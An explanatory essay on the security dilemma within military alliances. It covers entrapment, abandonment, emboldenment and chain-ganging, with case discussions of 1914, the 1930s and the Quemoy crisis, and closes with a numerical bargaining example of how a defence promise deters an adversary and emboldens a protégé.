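# Entrapment, Abandonment and Emboldened Allies: The Security Dilemma Within Alliances

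## What allies fear from each other

A military alliance is a formal agreement between states about what each will do if another faces war. Most alliances are defence pacts, which promise military help to a member that is attacked. Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, for example, obliges every member to assist any other that suffers an armed attack in Europe or North America, though each member decides for itself what help is necessary. No court can force a state to keep such a promise, and allies seldom want exactly the same things. Each ally fears that its partner will stay out of a war when it comes, but also that its partner will start one, and reassurances that ease one fear tend to worsen the other.

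The problem involves three parties. The patron, usually the stronger ally, promises to protect the protégé against an outside state, the adversary.

Suppose a small coastal state and a larger neighbour both claim an empty fishing island. The small state's patron, a distant naval power, uses a harbour there and promises to defend the state, but cares nothing for the island. The neighbour had been considering seizing the harbour town, and the promise deters it. But the small state, which had always left the island alone, now lands fifty soldiers there. If the neighbour shells them, the patron must either fight over an island it doesn't care about or let down an ally in full view of its other allies. If the patron had promised less, the small state might not have sent the soldiers. But the neighbour might have taken the town, or the small state might have become frightened and offered the neighbour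 the harbour in return for peace.

*High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin 2026) describes European members of NATO asking whether the United States would defend them, a question that became more pressing when Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025. Rubin sees the same risk for Australia, Japan and the Philippines, which rely on the United States as China grows stronger.

### Snyder's account

The ordinary security dilemma, a concept John Herz introduced in 1951, arises because no state can be sure what another intends. Steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make others less safe (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation under the security dilemma*), and those states respond in kind.

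The political scientist Glenn Snyder applied the security dilemma to relations within alliances in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). He separates two decisions, the first of which is whether to have allies at all. For this decision, he assumes that no state is aggressive but none can know this of the others, that all are about equally strong, and that war moves too fast for anyone to find allies once it has begun. He thought this last assumption had held only since about 1870. Under these conditions, each state seeks allies for fear of standing alone, and the states end up in rival blocs although none wanted a fight. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had all held back.

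Once the blocs exist, each member must decide how firmly to support its partners, and most of the later literature is about this second decision. It depends on two dangers, abandonment and entrapment. Abandonment is an ally's failure to give the support its partner counted on. Entrapment happens when an ally's risky or aggressive conduct draws a state into a conflict it would rather avoid. Snyder credited both concepts to Michael Mandelbaum's 1981 book *The Nuclear Revolution*.

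The two dangers pull against each other because both depend on what the partner expects. An ally that feels sure of support has little reason to desert or to look for another protector. It also has less reason to be careful. An ally in doubt will be more careful, and it may start looking elsewhere. Snyder's account of the benefits and costs comes to roughly this:

| What the commitment affects | Strong commitment | Weak commitment |
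|---|---|---|
| The ally's loyalty | Reassures the ally and lowers the risk of abandonment | Leaves the ally in doubt and raises that risk |
| The ally's conduct | May make the ally more stubborn and aggressive, which raises the risk of entrapment | Helps to hold the ally back |
| Bargaining inside the alliance | Costs leverage, since there is little left to withhold | Gives leverage, since support still has to be earned |
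| Other partners | Tends to close off alternative alliances | Keeps a change of partner possible |
| The adversary's side | May push the adversary and its allies closer together | Gives them less reason to close ranks |

The row on bargaining is the least intuitive. On Snyder's reasoning, a patron that pledges support without reservation has less influence over its partner. Restraint, meaning an ally's success in holding its partner back from risky action, depends on a threat to abandon the partner if it goes ahead, and such a patron can no longer make that threat credibly.

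How much a patron can use the threat of abandonment depends on what it would lose by carrying it out. Snyder distinguished direct dependence, the need for an ally's help in defending oneself, from indirect dependence, the interest in keeping the ally out of an enemy's hands. During the Cold War, Western Europe depended directly on the United States. The United States depended indirectly on Western Europe, because it did not need European troops to defend its own territory but had a strategic interest in containing Soviet power. A patron in that position can complain about its protégés but cannot easily abandon them, and the protégés are aware of this.

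### The second audience

The adversary also makes choices, and a state facing it must choose between firmness and conciliation. The right choice depends on what the adversary wants, which nobody outside its government knows for certain. Firmness stops an expansionist state, but it looks like a threat to a state that only wants to keep what it has, and tends to provoke a hostile response. Conciliation reassures a state that is content with what it has, but encourages an expansionist one to demand more. Snyder used the word "dilemma" only for this choice. A spiral of mutual alarm is one possible result, when both sides choose firmness.

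He treated relations with the ally and relations with the adversary as two games, but one move usually counts in both. Zagare and Kilgour (2006) explain in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* that cooperation means supporting the ally in the alliance game and conciliating the opponent in the adversary game, so cooperating in one generally means doing the opposite in the other. When the naval power declares that it stands with the small state, it also takes a firm line with the neighbour, whether or not it means to. If it offers the neighbour talks about the island, the small state will wonder what its patron is about to give away.

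Deterring an adversary and restraining an ally require conflicting methods as well as conflicting messages. A state deters an adversary by threatening to use force, but restrains an ally by threatening to withhold it. According to Snyder, a weak and ambiguous commitment improves a state's bargaining position with its ally, while a firm and explicit one gives it leverage over the adversary. The patron has to restrain the ally without alienating it and deter the adversary without provoking it.

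One way out is to warn the adversary in public and the ally in private. Snyder saw some promise in this, but diplomatic messages leak, and vague ones are easy to misread. He judged that misunderstanding is less likely when a state either plainly supports its ally and warns the adversary, or plainly restrains its ally and conciliates the adversary. He thought either approach might well keep the peace, though it would cause some resentment. The mixed strategy of warning both can turn out better or worse than either of these.

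Zagare and Kilgour find Snyder's two-game scheme "intuitive and needlessly imprecise", and they agree with the alliance scholar Timothy Crawford that separating the games is artificial. They propose a single formal game with three players instead. Their complaint is fair, because Snyder's scheme shows what a state is trading off but gives no way to work out how much commitment is best. Snyder also deliberately left out domestic politics by treating each state as one rational actor.

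### Four ways into trouble

Writers on alliances often use "entrapment" for any unwanted war that a state enters because of an ally. *How to entrap your protector* (Onea, 2024) quotes Snyder's definition, which covers any state "dragged into a conflict over an ally's interest" that it does not fully share, whether or not the ally acted recklessly. Narrower terms are more useful because the remedies differ. A patron can write a treaty that excludes wars its protégé starts. But short of having no treaty, it can do little about wars in which a blameless protégé is attacked, which are the wars it promised to fight.

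The test for each term is to take one thing out of the island story and ask what would have changed.

| Term | Meaning | What to take out |
|---|---|---|
| Emboldenment | A protégé demands more or provokes more because it expects help | The promise. If the small state would then have left the island alone, the promise emboldened it. |
| Entrapment | An ally's risky or aggressive conduct draws a state into a conflict it would rather avoid | The landing. If the patron would then have stayed at peace, the protégé entrapped it. |
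| Entanglement | An alliance obligation draws a state into a conflict, whether or not the ally behaved recklessly | The treaty. If the patron would then have stayed out, its obligation entangled it. |
| Chain-ganging | A state follows a reckless ally into war because it cannot afford the ally's defeat or defection | The patron's need for the ally. If it would then have let the ally lose, that need pulled it in. |

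A single war can meet several of these tests. Emboldenment often comes first. *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager 2024) describes how support can lead a protégé to risk conflict, which makes it more likely that the patron will have to step in. But emboldenment doesn't always lead to entrapment. The protégé may do no more than send a rude diplomatic note, or the patron may refuse to fight.

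Entrapment can also happen without emboldenment. Onea separates cases by whether the protégé assumed that its protector would come to its aid. If it did, its risk-taking was moral hazard. If it expected a refusal and set out to overcome it, Onea calls this classic entrapment, a deliberate strategy of the weak. His example is the Ottoman Empire drawing Britain towards the Crimean War in 1853. He also describes reverse entrapment, in which the stronger ally pulls in the weaker, as in the Warsaw Pact's invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

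All four tests depend on judging what would have happened otherwise, and entrapment is the hardest to establish because by the time a government goes to war it has usually found its own reasons, which a historian can always point to. Onea proposes establishing what the patron would have fought for at the start of the crisis, then checking whether the protégé led it to go further. That seems the right comparison, but it needs good records of what ministers thought before anyone knew there would be a war.

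### Deterring the enemy and restraining the friend

For the patron, the problem is how to deter the adversary without emboldening the protégé. Benson's *Constructing International Security* collects the names several scholars have given it. Snyder and Paul Diesing called it the "deterrence-versus-restraint" dilemma in 1977. Robert Jervis called it "dual deterrence" in 1994, since the patron has to deter two parties at once. In 1997, James Fearon called it the problem of moral hazard in alliances and extended deterrence.

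Extended deterrence means threatening to fight on someone else's behalf. It is harder than deterring an attack on oneself, because many people who trust a country to defend its own territory doubt that it will accept heavy losses for another's. The standard advice has therefore been to make the promise as strong and public as possible. The argument against this is moral hazard, an insurance term for taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. A protégé may take more risks if it expects its patron's army to defend it.

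In 1954, Communist China began shelling Quemoy, an offshore island held by Chiang Kai-shek's Taiwan-based Nationalists. In Benson's account, the Eisenhower administration wanted to protect Taiwan but did not trust Chiang with a guarantee for the offshore islands. These were a few miles from the mainland, and the two sides were already skirmishing there, so Washington would have struggled to tell who had started the next clash. The treaty it signed that year covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores by name, and other territories only if the two governments later agreed to include them. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the approach "deterrence by uncertainty" and remarked that the treaty would not let the Nationalists involve the United States in a war with Communist China.

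The deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a loophole in a promise weakens the threat if the adversary can see it. Benson replies that this leaves out the protégé, whose behaviour also changes when the promise becomes less certain. He sorts promises by how they deal with that effect on the protégé. An unconditional commitment promises help however the conflict began. A conditional one promises help only if a stated event occurs, usually an attack by the adversary. An ambiguous one leaves open whether help will come, and theorists model it as a probability of intervention.

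A promise to an ally can sometimes deter an adversary and restrain the ally at the same time. Zagare and Kilgour cite Germany's 1879 defensive alliance with Austria-Hungary, which Germany intended partly to discourage a Russian challenge and partly to nudge Austria-Hungary into settling its quarrel with Russia over the Balkans. By 1881 all three countries were partners in the Three Emperors' League. The example offers limited reassurance, however, because Germany later gave Austria-Hungary the "blank check" of 1914, which became the standard warning against unconditional support.

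Emboldenment may also do some good. Benson and two co-authors (2013) argue that under some conditions the protégé's added aggressiveness strengthens deterrence. If they are right, an alliance that emboldens a protégé does not necessarily make war more likely.

### What could count as evidence

Historians can read what ministers told each other, which is the most direct evidence of fear and motive. Snyder's *Alliance politics* (1997) examined twenty-two episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914. Such work covers few cases, all from one European era. Formal models show what rational states would do under stated assumptions, but not whether real states meet those assumptions. Treaty texts record the conditions governments wrote into their promises, though a government may behave differently when it has to keep them.

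Statistical studies cover many more cases. They usually rely on datasets of militarized disputes, which are threats, displays or uses of force between states. Their results are hard to interpret because states do not form alliances at random. In a University of Georgia dissertation on bilateral defensive alliances since the Second World War, Leppo found that deeper alliances were associated with a higher likelihood of conflict. The deeper agreements may have emboldened the allies, or the allies may have made deeper agreements because they expected trouble. Leppo's abstract is consistent with both explanations. Successful deterrence is also difficult to measure, because the datasets do not record attacks that never happened.

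Survey experiments avoid the first difficulty by assigning the alliance at random. Leppo also ran one, varying the level of threat and the precision of a treaty to see how much participants thought breaking the treaty would damage a state's reputation. The participants were students, who did not have to decide whether to send troops or answer to an ally.

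## The number of great powers and the outbreak of war in 1914

How hard it is to choose between supporting an ally and restraining it depends on how badly the allies need each other. That need was very different in Europe before 1914 and in the Cold War. Pre-1914 Europe was multipolar, with several great powers of roughly similar strength, while the Cold War world was bipolar, with two superpowers far stronger than any other state. Glenn Snyder judged the dilemma more severe in multipolar alliances, drawing heavily on Kenneth Waltz's explanation of why it should be.

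### Why equals are hard to discipline

Waltz founded neorealism, which explains the behaviour of states by the lack of any authority above them and the number of great powers, rather than by the character of their leaders. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) considers a state that is one of, say, five great powers. It cannot match a hostile bloc alone, so the loss of one major ally might decide a war. Its allies can also change sides. The state therefore needs a policy that satisfies its present partners without putting off possible new ones, which leaves it little freedom to follow the policy it would prefer. In a crisis, Waltz argues, the weaker or more adventurous ally is likely to set the course for its whole side, because its partners can't risk letting it lose or showing the enemy that they disagree.

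The United States and the Soviet Union had more freedom than the great powers of 1914, because they relied mainly on their own strength and their protégés had few other places to go. Waltz's example is the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt and presented Washington with an accomplished fact, much as Austria-Hungary had done to Germany in 1914. The United States opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, without endangering itself or the alliance. On Waltz's account, Germany could not have opposed Austria-Hungary in the same way, because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe.

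The comparison between Suez and 1914 is a little too neat because the stakes differed. Britain and France stood to lose a canal and a good deal of prestige, while the leaders in Vienna believed that their empire's survival was at stake. An ally that fears for its survival is harder to restrain, however many great powers there are. Germany and Austria-Hungary also did not depend on each other quite equally before 1914. Austria-Hungary depended on Germany directly, but Germany's dependence was mostly indirect because, as Snyder points out, it could hold its own against Russia provided Russia had not already conquered Austria-Hungary.

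Waltz expected miscalculation in a world of several great powers, because nobody is sure who threatens whom or who will respond, and overreaction in a world of two, because each treats any gain by the other as its own loss. He preferred overreaction because at worst it leads to spending on unneeded weapons and perhaps some limited wars. That judgment may understate the harm such wars did to people in Korea and Vietnam. Crisis datasets allow a much broader test than Suez alone of whether patrons usually restrained their protégés during the Cold War.

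### Two opposite mistakes

Waltz used the existence of several great powers to explain both world wars, which began in opposite ways. Before 1914 the powers stuck to their allies too closely. In the 1930s they engaged in buck-passing, which means leaving others to stop a dangerous state. When Hitler's troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was an occasion for Britain to take the lead.

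A theory that fits both behaviours cannot predict which mistake a government is about to make. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990) tried to fix this in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* by adding one variable from Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma: whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. ("Snyder" alone still refers to Glenn Snyder, a different scholar.)

Their argument begins with several powers of similar strength, each of which needs allies to keep an aggressor from dominating the rest. If governments believe that attack is easy, they fear that an ally might collapse within weeks, before help could arrive, and that its collapse would upset the whole balance. Each state therefore engages in chain-ganging, promising its allies support in advance and planning to fight at full strength from the first day rather than waiting to see who started the quarrel.

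If states believe that defence is easy, they think an ally under attack can probably hold out alone. Even if the ally loses, the winner will be exhausted, while the states that stayed out will have kept their full strength. Standing aside looks safe and even advantageous, so each state hopes that another will do the fighting.

The argument depends on what soldiers and politicians believed about warfare, and Christensen and Jack Snyder think those beliefs were almost exactly wrong in both 1914 and the late 1930s. In 1914 most people expected quick victories, although machine guns and trenches favoured defenders. By the late 1930s most people expected another stalemate, although tanks and aircraft now favoured attackers. Christensen and Snyder explain the error by arguing that people tend to assume the next war will resemble the last one and that armies free of civilian control tend to prefer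 offensive plans.

The argument also depends on geography. Europe resembled a checkerboard, in which a state's neighbour was often its enemy and the enemy's other neighbour was its natural friend. Christensen and Jack Snyder expect this pattern to be less clear where sea and air power matter more than land borders.

### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and decided to deal harshly with it, after Germany pledged unconditional support in the first week of July. Russia backed Serbia, France backed Russia, and by early August five great powers were at war.

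Austria-Hungary had good reason to value the German promise. A page on the history site Roads to the Great War, *Now all roads lead to France and heavy is the tread* (2023), cites John Maurer's observation that Russian leaders knew a confrontation with Austria-Hungary carried a high risk of war with Germany. That knowledge gave Vienna more leverage in a crisis than its own army did. But Germany had failed to support Austria-Hungary in the Second Balkan War of 1913, and the same page cites G. J. Meyer's view that Berlin then resolved never to give Vienna cause to doubt its support again.

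Germany's military planning made this dependence worse. The Schlieffen Plan called for defeating France quickly before turning on Russia. An earlier chief of staff, the elder Moltke, had favoured a limited attack on Russia and a purely defensive stance in the west, which might have kept a Balkan war in eastern Europe, but Schlieffen thought the French would break through such a defence. Sending most of the army west left few troops facing Russia in the first weeks, so Germany had to rely on Austria-Hungary to hold the Russians. Christensen and Jack Snyder conclude that Germany had to run risks to keep its ally's strength intact, and that this made a war in eastern Europe more likely.

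Frank Zagare's *After Sarajevo* uses a game model to explain why Germany pledged to support Austria-Hungary in 1914, giving a weaker ally control over whether Germany went to war. The players in the model are unsure of one another's preferences. Zagare finds an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would gain by changing alone, that matches both the pledge and what German and Austrian leaders actually believed. The pledge can therefore make sense without assuming that German leaders were irrational.

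France came to fear abandonment more than entrapment. It had given Russia only tepid support in a 1909 confrontation over Bosnia, and Russia did the same two years later in France's dispute with Germany over Morocco. French leaders came to think war with Germany was close to inevitable. They expected the first battles to decide it, so they needed Russia to attack as soon as war began. In November 1912 Austria-Hungary mobilized part of its army to limit Serbia's gains in the First Balkan War. The Russians reviewed their stocks and concluded that they could not fight. According to the historian A. J. P. Taylor, they tried repeatedly to get the French leader Raymond Poincaré to refuse them support, so that they could blame France for their own caution. Poincaré told them that France would fight if Russia did. His war minister scolded the Russian military attaché for Russia's weak response.

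France had little leverage over Russia because what Snyder calls the "balance of dependence" between them favoured Russia, so France tightened that alliance by promising more itself. France had the stronger bargaining position with Britain and used it to obtain a firmer British commitment.

The Russian case is the best evidence that beliefs about attack mattered. As late as 1910 the Russian general staff expected Germany to strike Russia first if war came over the Balkans, yet it resisted a closer military tie with France. Its officers wanted to finish mobilizing before they advanced, which would have put them two weeks behind the French. After about 1911 they believed that Germany would almost certainly attack France first. Russia then drew closer to France, because its planners feared that France would be routed and make a separate peace. If states sought allies mainly when they expected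 to be the next target, Russia should have had less interest in the alliance after 1911. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army was ready. The Germans moved two army corps from the west to meet the invasion, and destroyed a Russian army of a hundred thousand men at Tannenberg.

Britain faced the same enemies and weapons, but it had the Channel and the strongest navy. It made the vaguest promises of any major power and at first sent about four divisions. Lloyd George, then a senior minister, had predicted in 1912 that a German offensive in France would bog down and that a modest British effort would keep up French morale. Britain's behaviour supports the argument because it felt safest and committed itself least.

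The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, avoided saying clearly whether Britain would fight. According to Snyder, he understood that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia alarmed Germany, but feared that both countries would abandon him if he tried to reassure Berlin. His warning to Germany that Britain could not stay neutral came too late to affect German decisions. Luigi Albertini, who wrote a standard history of the crisis, thought a clear stance either way could have prevented the war, but Taylor disagreed. Zagare and Kilgour later modelled Grey's vagueness as a deliberate attempt to deter one side without encouraging the other.

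This supports Christensen and Jack Snyder fairly well, but much of their evidence comes from staff talks and crises between 1910 and 1912. It shows what governments expected from a war more clearly than why ministers chose one in July 1914. The French were also pushing harder than the Russians in 1912, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a reckless ally dragged them along.

### The late 1930s

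During the Munich crisis of September 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, the Czechs had thirty-four well-equipped divisions. Germany would have needed most of its army to defeat them, which would have given France a seven-to-one advantage in the west, where the German fortifications consisted of 517 bunkers. France did not fight then, but it went to war over Poland a year later, when Germany had 11,283 bunkers in the west and had increased its forces there from eight divisions to thirty-five. By then, Britain had guaranteed Poland and begun to enlarge its army, and the French believed that they and the British could together hold off a German attack.

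Stalin also expected defenders to hold out. He thought France and Britain could resist Germany for a long time without Soviet help, and that even a German victory would leave Germany weak. When France fell in 1940, he asked his colleagues whether the French couldn't have put up any resistance at all.

Beliefs about the strength of defence may have caused some of the buck-passing, but Christensen and Jack Snyder report evidence that the wish to pass the buck also caused some of those beliefs. In 1938 General Gamelin, the French chief of staff, told French politicians that attacking the German fortifications would mean "a modernized Somme", but he told the British prime minister that a joint offensive would surely succeed. He seems to have adjusted his view of defence to suit his audience. In Britain, the strategist Basil Liddell Hart first decided that Britain should send few troops to Europe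 and later worked out why defence was strong enough to permit it.

Governments in the 1930s may also have avoided firm alliances because they blamed such alliances for the war in 1914. On this rival explanation, fear of entrapment caused the buck-passing, and beliefs about whether attack or defense had the advantage were secondary. Christensen and Jack Snyder found little evidence for it, but they add that it was not a major focus of their research. That leaves a large gap in the evidence, because the two explanations predict much the same behavior.

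### Tierney's objection

In *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011), the most direct attack on the idea, Dominic Tierney argues that its logic is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the outbreak of the First World War, the standard example.

Ashleigh Croucher's 2011 student essay for E-International Relations quotes his version of the mechanism, in which a peaceful ally, the dove, cannot credibly threaten to stay out of a war. Its warlike partner, the hawk, knows this and behaves recklessly.

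The argument is weakest in assuming that the hawk can be confident of the dove's support. If the allies are about equally strong, they need each other equally. Austria-Hungary could not expect to beat Russia alone, so it had to be nearly certain of German help before it moved. Refusing help at that point would have harmed Germany much less than refusing once Austrian armies were losing. The dove is forced to support the hawk only if it waits until the fighting starts to decide, or if the hawk is sure that the dove will give in then.

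Tierney draws on research about how allies restrain each other, and considers how their relative power and interests affect the outcome. Interests matter because a state that shares a reckless ally's aims may join it in war by choice rather than through entrapment.

The core objection to using 1914 as an example of entrapment is that Germany may have wanted the war. Croucher sets out the view that Austria-Hungary and Germany started it intentionally, which goes back to the German historian Fritz Fischer and has gained ground among later writers. Richard Hamilton and Holger Herwig concluded that the leaders in Vienna were the first to choose war and did so "with plan and foresight". If Berlin wanted that war as well, Austria-Hungary didn't entrap it. Jack Snyder later wrote about a related puzzle, the idea that every power favoured 1914 as the year for war, and debated it with Jack Levy in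 *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (2015). If every power did prefer fighting then to fighting later, none of them needed an ally to draw it in.

Allies had also restrained each other shortly before the war. During the crisis of 1912, the Russians believed that Germany was holding Austria-Hungary back, and in 1913 Germany declined to support Austria-Hungary. The number of great powers, the alliances and the general faith in attack were the same in 1914, so something else must have changed. One possible change is Germany's regret over withholding support in 1913, though such regret is itself a fear of losing an ally.

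Glenn Snyder came to the opposite conclusion from Tierney. In the passages from his 1997 book that Croucher quotes, he calls chain-ganging "the rule in the pre-1914 period" and says that the powers ranked the loss of an ally as worse than war. But his 1984 article had noted then-recent work suggesting that Germany wanted the war. Both can be true, because a government may want a local war, accept the risk of a larger one, and still dread losing its only reliable ally.

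Christensen and Jack Snyder replied the same year in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*. They write that Tierney attributes to them a theory they do not hold, because they tried to explain why European wars spread across the continent, not why they began. On this reading, the question is why a quarrel between Vienna and Belgrade led to armies marching into Belgium and East Prussia within weeks, regardless of who wanted to crush Serbia. The fear of an ally's rapid defeat explains a lot of this.

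The reply is mostly fair to the 1990 article, which describes alliances as magnifying local disputes, but the article also says that Germany's dependence on Austria-Hungary made a war in eastern Europe more likely to break out. The start and the spread of the war are also hard to separate. Austria-Hungary secured the German pledge before it acted. If it would have left Serbia alone without that pledge, the alliance helped to start the war by emboldening Austria-Hungary, even though Germany was quite willing. Emboldenment is a different process from chain-ganging, and the case for it in 1914 is stronger. The need for allies explains much of the war's spread, most clearly Russia's rush into East Prussia. The idea that allies dragged peaceful powers into war fits 1914 poorly.

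### Several major powers again

Recent writers have applied these arguments to a world in which the United States and China are the strongest states but others are gaining ground. Mason Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applies the 1990 theory to America's Asian allies. He expects that they will no longer be able to stay friendly with both Washington and Beijing as the rivalry sharpens. He judges that defence has the advantage in the region, and so predicts that in a conflict they are more likely to pass the buck than to chain-gang. If he is right, the United States should worry more about allies leaving it to fight alone than about allies rushing into a war. His prediction depends, however, on governments sharing his view of defence. Defenders also had the advantage in 1914, but this did not restrain the great powers because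 their leaders did not believe it.

The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, is fairly relaxed about multipolarity. Stimson's *Assumption Testing* (2023) describes the emerging system as "unbalanced multipolarity", in which a few states lead but capable middle powers have more influence than before. It accepts that more wars occur in multipolar periods, but finds that the additional wars are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between great powers. It also warns that an American attempt to build large blocs against China might raise the risk of direct conflict. Stacie Goddard, a political scientist at Wellesley College, criticizes John Mearsheimer on similar grounds, arguing that an obsession with an improbable great-power war could distract governments from the economic and diplomatic tools that might prevent one.

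Joseph Ruggiero, a doctoral candidate at Princeton, uses data on international disputes from 1816 to 2014 to study why some conflicts spread and others don't. He estimates that economic ties discourage outsiders from joining a war, which keeps wars smaller but leads to more attacks, because attackers have fewer opponents to fear. If he is right, less chain-ganging could mean more wars. He also estimates that China is becoming less willing to fight over Taiwan, because it is more likely to face American opposition and less likely to get Russian support.

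All of these forecasts rest on limited historical evidence. Stimson notes that multipolarity has been by far the most common arrangement. There are therefore few other systems to compare it with. The main bipolar case is the Cold War, which was also the first great-power rivalry with nuclear weapons. Those weapons would probably have made both superpowers less dependent on allies regardless of the number of great powers. Scholars also disagree about which periods belong in which category. Of three studies that Stimson cites, one classifies the world of 1919 as unipolar (dominated by one power), another as balanced multipolar and the third as unbalanced multipolar.

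The theory of chain-ganging and buck-passing rests on even less evidence. Christensen and Jack Snyder knew how both world wars had turned out when they chose the variable that distinguishes them. They examined several countries each time, but those countries were reacting to one another, so they don't count as independent tests. Such cases can show that a mechanism is possible, and it can sometimes be traced in documents, as with the Russian war plans, but they can't show how often it operates. Christensen and Snyder mention one period that complicates their pattern. In the 1880s Europe had several great powers and its leaders thought defence was strong, yet the result was peace. Each power looked too well defended to attack, but German foreign policy was also being run by Bismarck, an unusually skilful diplomat with limited aims.

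## How a defence promise deters an enemy and emboldens an ally

Germany's pledge of July 1914 influenced Austria-Hungary's leaders because they believed it. A promise that nobody expects the patron to keep will neither deter the adversary nor embolden the protégé. Formal theories of alliances therefore begin with why anyone would believe such a promise.

### What makes a promise believable

A patron that does not intend to fight gains as much from promising to fight as one that does. Both will make the promise, so the adversary cannot tell from it whether the patron would fight. Governments tried to solve this problem long before anyone theorised about it. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, describes Greek city-states swearing oaths to one another and, when oaths were not enough, exchanging hostages whom each side would kill if the other broke an agreement.

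Credibility became an acute problem in 1954, when the Eisenhower administration announced that it would answer even minor attacks on its allies with nuclear war against the Soviet Union. Thomas Schelling doubted that anyone would believe the threat, because the Soviet Union could retaliate. He proposed that a government making a threat leave itself as little choice as possible about carrying it out.

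Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, used game models to compare two ways leaders can signal their interests. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that will hurt them politically only if they back down, or they can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilizing troops, which is lost whatever happens next. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war because they may end up fighting over things they would otherwise have let go. He also found that leaders in his models never bluff, which he admitted does not fit every real case.

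A written alliance can tie hands and sink costs at once. Morrow (1994), in *Alliances, Credibility, and Peacetime Costs*, models a crisis in which one state makes demands on a second, and a third state wants those demands to fail. He compares what happens without an alliance to what happens when the second and third states can form one before the crisis. The alliance helps them fight together, but it also burdens them in peacetime. A state that cares little about its partner has less reason to accept that burden, so accepting it is a sign of real interest. The sign is not conclusive, and Morrow notes that many allies break their promises in wartime.

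Both the adversary and the protégé respond to the signal. In Smith's (1997) model in *Extended deterrence and alliance formation*, a defensive alliance makes outsiders less likely to attack its members, and members more likely to resist if attacked. There are fewer attacks, but a larger share of them lead to fighting rather than surrender. Smith concludes that the total number of wars could go up or down.

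Benson criticises Schelling for overlooking the protégé's reaction, and the same criticism applies to Fearon. Trager argues that this reaction is why an adversary can believe a patron, even when making the statement requires no sacrifice. Speaking up for a protégé may embolden it, which a patron that doesn't want to fight has good reason to avoid. If the patron speaks up anyway, the adversary can infer that the patron is probably serious, so on Trager's account moral hazard helps make the promise credible.

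### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A protégé and an adversary dispute a territory that they could divide. The whole territory is worth 1, and the protégé now holds half, so its share *s* is 0.5. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting itself. The protégé's chance of winning alone, *p*, is 0.3. The patron's help would raise that chance by *r* = 0.5.

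Without help, the protégé can expect 0.3 from a war minus its war cost of 0.1, or 0.2. The adversary can expect 0.7 minus 0.1, or 0.6. The protégé would therefore accept any settlement that gives it at least 0.2, and the adversary would accept any that gives the protégé at most 0.4. In general, the range of settlements that both sides would accept rather than fight runs from the protégé's chance of winning minus its own war cost to that chance plus the adversary's war cost.

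| | Without help | With certain help |
|---|---|---|
| Protégé's chance of winning | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Value of war to the protégé | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Value of war to the adversary | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Shares for the protégé that both prefer to war | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Side that wants to change the even split | Adversary | Protégé |

The protégé's present share lies outside both ranges. When the protégé has no patron, the adversary holds 0.5 but could expect 0.6 from a war, so it demands more. A promise of help that is certain to be kept deters the adversary, because war is now worth only 0.1 to it. But the same promise emboldens the protégé, which holds 0.5 and can now expect 0.7 from a war, so it demands more.

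In this example, the patron is too strong. If its help had added between 0.1 and 0.3 to the protégé's chance of winning, neither side would have gained by fighting rather than accepting the even split. A great power can't easily adjust its strength so precisely, which is one reason to consider making its help less certain instead.

### Why larger demands need not lead to war

The promise in the example changes who makes demands, but it doesn't cause a war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon describes the central puzzle about war as why it recurs even though it is so costly. With or without the patron, the two sides' expected gains from fighting add up to 0.8, while the territory is worth 1, so settling always saves 0.2. The patron's promise moves the range of acceptable settlements a long way in the protégé's favour without changing its width. An adversary that understands its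 position will give up territory rather than fight for it, so the promise moves the border without a war, even though the patron may have wanted only to protect the existing one.

The political scientist Amy Yuen reached a similar conclusion from a formal model in 2009. According to *Ally provocateur* (Benson, Bentley and Ray, 2013), she argued that alliance commitments may make a protégé bargain more aggressively but have "little or no effect" on the probability of war. Her argument challenges the older literature on entrapment. Benson, Bentley and Ray point out that few studies explain why a protégé that expects help would start a war instead of using that expectation to get a better deal.

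Yuen also found that a protégé with a willing patron will concede when the adversary's demand is small compared with the damage the protégé would suffer in a war. In the example, if that damage were 0.4 instead of 0.1, fighting with the patron's help would be worth only 0.4 to the protégé, so it would rather hand over a tenth of the territory than fight.

The example assumes that everyone knows everyone else's chances and costs. Uncertainty can cause war, but not every kind of uncertainty makes a defence promise more dangerous. Suppose that war costs the adversary either 0.05 or 0.15, that only the adversary knows which, and that the protégé makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If help is certain, the protégé can demand 0.85, which the adversary will accept either way, or gamble on 0.95, which the adversary will accept only if its costs are high. The gamble is worth taking if the protégé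 thinks high costs are more than 60 per cent likely. Without help, the protégé must choose between 0.35 and 0.45, and the threshold for gambling is still 60 per cent. The promise therefore raises every demand by 0.5 but doesn't make the protégé more willing to gamble.

Disagreement about whether the patron will keep its promise is more dangerous. A protégé that is sure the patron will come will accept nothing below 0.7, while an adversary that is sure the patron will stay at home will leave the protégé no more than 0.4. No division satisfies both, and one will discover its mistake too late. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* links unreliable allies to this danger, because doubt about whether they will keep their word can create conflicting expectations and make deterrence more likely to fail.

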